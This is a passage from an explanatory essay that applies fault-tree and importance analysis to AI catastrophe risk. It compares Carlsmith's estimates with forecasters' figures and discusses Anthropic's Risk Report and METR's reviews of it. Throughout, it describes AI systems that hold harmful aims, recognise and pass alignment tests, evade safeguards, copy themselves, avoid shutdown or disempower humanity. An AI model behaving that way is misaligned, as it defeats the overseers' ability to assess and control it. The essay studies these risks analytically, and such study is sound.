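In the earlier fault tree for a power grid, either criminals or a rogue AI system could begin an attack, and monitoring also had to fail. The total risk was 1.9 percent. If criminals were certain to gain access, the chance of at least one kind of attack would be 55 percent and the total risk would be 5.5 percent. If they could never gain access, only the rogue system could attack, and the total risk would be 1 percent.

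| Event | Probability | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring fails | 10% | 19 points | 100% | 10 |
| Criminals gain access | 20% | 4.5 points | 47% | 2.9 |
| Refusal training fails | 50% | 1.8 points | 47% | 1.5 |

Monitoring comes first on every measure because both routes need it to fail.

In a pure chain, these measures add almost no information. Making any step impossible brings the risk to zero, so every step has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 100 percent. The other two measures just rank the steps from least to most likely. Risk achievement worth is one divided by the step's probability, and the last column of the table gives it for each of Carlsmith's premises.

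The measures become informative when some routes to catastrophe skip some steps. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that futures in which safety is easy are a quarter as dangerous as those in which it is hard. Including the risk from these easy futures brings Carlsmith's total to about 7.1 percent. Halving the probability that safety is hard then cuts the risk by only 27 percent, because catastrophe can still happen when safety is easy. Halving any of his other five probabilities still cuts the risk by half.

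Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth can give opposite impressions of a safeguard that works well. In the power grid example, suppose engineers improve the sandbox so that it fails 1 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. The total risk falls to about 1.02 percent, and the sandbox's Fussell-Vesely importance is only 2 percent, so improving it further would reduce the risk very little. But its risk achievement worth is 2.8, which means the risk would nearly triple if the sandbox stopped working. An analyst needs Fussell-Vesely importance to decide what to improve and risk achievement worth to decide what to protect.

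Neither measure accounts for a route the analyst left out. Changing one event at a time can also hide a common cause, such as a flood that stops every generator, unless the analyst includes it in the tree as a separate event.

### Which step explains a disagreement

Carlsmith's product is about 25 times the product of the superforecasters' medians from May 2023. We can divide each of his figures by theirs to get six ratios, which multiply to 24.6. Dividing the logarithm of each ratio by the logarithm of 24.6 gives that premise's share of the gap. The shares add up to 100 percent because logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

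| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 65% | 80% | 0.81 | −6% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | −4% |
| Difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.69 | −12% |
| Damage | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 27% |

A negative share means the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about that premise. Disempowerment accounts for about 65 percent of the gap, more than twice the share of any other premise.

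Measuring the shares in percentage points would make them depend on which forecast the analyst starts from. If Carlsmith adopted the superforecasters' 5 percent for disempowerment, his total would fall by 4.5 points, or 91 percent of the gap. If the superforecasters adopted his 40 percent, their total would rise by 1.5 points, or 30 percent of the gap. The logarithmic share is the same in both directions.

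Disempowerment also accounts for the largest share of the gap in two other comparisons. It makes up 62 percent of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters' medians from September 2022. Soares, who is far more pessimistic than Carlsmith, answered the three-premise version, and the premise that unsafe systems would disempower humanity accounts for 55 percent of the gap between them. Carlsmith's critics on both sides therefore disagree with him most about whether people could stop a dangerous system.

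However, some of the 65 percent may come from a misunderstanding, since at least two superforecasters seem to have judged the later premises without assuming the earlier ones were true. Both sides should check that they are imagining the same situation before looking for new evidence.

### Questions that would change people's minds

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute matched 11 AI sceptics with 11 people concerned about AI risk to look for evidence that might settle such disagreements. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the two groups read, made forecasts and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

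The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public were giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

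The participants also looked for "cruxes", which in this study were questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Most of these questions had to have an answer by 2030. For each question, a participant estimated how likely a "yes" was, and how likely catastrophe would be after a "yes" and after a "no". Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its "value of information", which is the expected change in a person's belief from learning the answer.

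They give the example of a concerned person who puts the risk at 25 percent and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the answer to some question will be "yes". A "yes" would lower the estimate to 6.2 percent, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7 percent. The two possible estimates have to average out to the present one:

0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

If they didn't, the person should already have a different estimate. The size of the change, averaged over both answers, is about 7.5 percentage points. A question is worth much less if the surprising answer would cause a huge change but almost certainly won't come. At least half of the participants in each group had a question that was about as informative as this one or more so.

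A question can be informative to both groups without bringing them together, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much learning each answer would narrow the gap between pairs of people from opposite groups. One of the best questions was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the median pair's gap from 22.7 to 21.5 points, about 5 percent.

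Part of the reason is that the groups would learn most from different things. The concerned participants' best questions tended to be about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The Forecasting Research Institute also says that people who disagree this much probably won't find a single question that brings them much closer, because they would already disagree less if such a question existed. We also can't add up the value of several questions, because the study didn't measure how their answers were linked.

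The early steps explained little of the disagreement. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. The two groups differed more over how long AI would take to go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. The last two affect Carlsmith's disempowerment premise, which also explains most of the gap between his estimate and the superforecasters'.

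The deadline mattered a lot too. When asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. A deadline works like an extra step in a chain, because the catastrophe also has to happen in time.

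The 22 people in the study were chosen because they disagreed, so they can't represent everyone who has a view on AI. The study also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. That excluded futures in which people survive without power, which Carlsmith's definition included.

Rosenberg and colleagues published the work in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The institute has also worked on "conditional trees", in which AI experts help build a tree of linked questions chosen to be as informative as possible about the risk. Another idea was to ask how far one group's view of the risk would move if the other group were right about how likely each answer was. This would help when the concerned group expects a dangerous demonstration and the sceptics don't, since seeing one might change the sceptics' minds.

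### What a low estimate rests on

A company that judges its AI models safe also needs to know which step keeps the risk low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its assessment of misalignment risk with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Three concern misalignment, which Anthropic considers either unlikely or unlikely to do much harm. Two concern safeguards that would limit the harm. The last two are that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat and that there is little risk of anyone deliberately making a model misaligned.

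Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that widely affects its behaviour without anyone noticing. It gives four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. None supports more than "unlikely" by itself, but together they can support "very unlikely" if they don't all depend on the same assumption. A model that recognises when it is being tested could weaken several of them at once, and Anthropic lists this possibility among its report's limitations.

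Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the catastrophic risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

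The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

The same low total can be much more or less fragile depending on what supports it. Two invented companies illustrate this.

| | Company A | Company B |
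|---|---|---|
| Model is capable of causing a catastrophe | 1% | 50% |
| It has harmful aims | 30% | 3% |
| Safeguards fail | 50% | 10% |
| **Total** | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| **Total if the model is certainly capable** | 15% | 0.3% |

Company A's safety depends on its model being weak, so a more capable model could multiply the company's risk by 100 even if its training and safeguards got no worse. The same change would only double Company B's risk. A more capable model might also be better at evading Company A's safeguards. If the safeguards' failure rate rose to 80 percent, Company A's total risk would reach 24 percent.

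If METR is right, Anthropic's position in July was more like Company A's, though the real probabilities may be very different. Limited capabilities had supported METR's judgements for some time. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4, it thought the model might in theory be doing significant misaligned reasoning that the company's tests would miss, but considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. When METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were.

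The support from limited capabilities is getting weaker and harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers, though still unlikely to automate AI research fully. The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

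An AI system that can do AI research may still be unable to cause a catastrophe, but that research could help it gain the missing abilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A judgement that July's models were too weak to be dangerous doesn't cover later ones. As capabilities grow, Anthropic has to show that the models' aims or the safeguards are good enough to keep the risk low.

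Evidence for those steps is hard to get. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that a model may do well on alignment tests because it learned to pass them in training. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, considers most companies' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

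### A checklist for one scenario

An analyst can look for the most important step by working through six tasks:

1. State the outcome and the deadline, and check that the outcome really needs each step.
2. Add any routes that skip a step.
3. Give each step a low and a high figure, and recalculate the total with each.
4. Look for causes that would move several steps together.
5. Ask what keeps the total low, and recalculate without it.
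6. Compare how much the available tests could change the total.

In the made-up scenario from the beginning, a capable system (0.2), harmful aims (0.3) and failed safeguards (0.5) lead to a catastrophic attack on critical infrastructure by 2035.

As before, a second route, through criminals, raises the total from 3 to 5 percent. Suppose criminals cause a catastrophe only if the capable system has no harmful aims of its own and the safeguards fail. The third task, with the same ranges, now gives different results.

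| Step | Plausible range | Total including criminals |
|---|---|---|
| Capable system | 0.15 to 0.25 | 3.75% to 6.25% |
| Harmful aims | 0.03 to 0.9 | 3.1% to 9.3% |
| Safeguards fail | 0.3 to 0.8 | 3% to 8% |

Harmful aims could change the original total by a factor of 30 but change the new one by only a factor of three, because even if few systems have harmful aims, criminals can still misuse the others. The safeguards now matter almost as much as the aims, since they protect against both harmful aims and misuse.

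For the fourth task, suppose the capable system arrives early, leaving researchers less time to prepare. That might raise the figure for harmful aims to 0.5 and the safeguards' failure rate to 0.7. Together these changes bring the total to 9 percent, almost as high as the total when only the figure for harmful aims is set to its worst value.

The low probability of a capable system reduces the total risk more than any other step. If the company has already built one, the risk rises from 5 percent to 25 percent. An analyst should therefore decide in advance what evidence of capability would trigger a new assessment.

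Finally, suppose a series of staged attacks is equally likely to show that the safeguards fail 30 or 70 percent of the time. The total would move by 2 percentage points, from 5 percent to either 3 or 7 percent. A test of the system's aims might change the total much less. Suppose 95 percent of systems with good aims pass it, but 85 percent of systems with harmful aims also pass because they recognise the test. A pass would lower the total only from 5 to 4.8 percent. A failure would raise it to 6.9 percent but has only an 8 percent chance of happening, so the average change is about 0.3 points. Although harmful aims have the widest range, the analyst would learn more from testing the safeguards until someone develops a test of aims that is harder to recognise.
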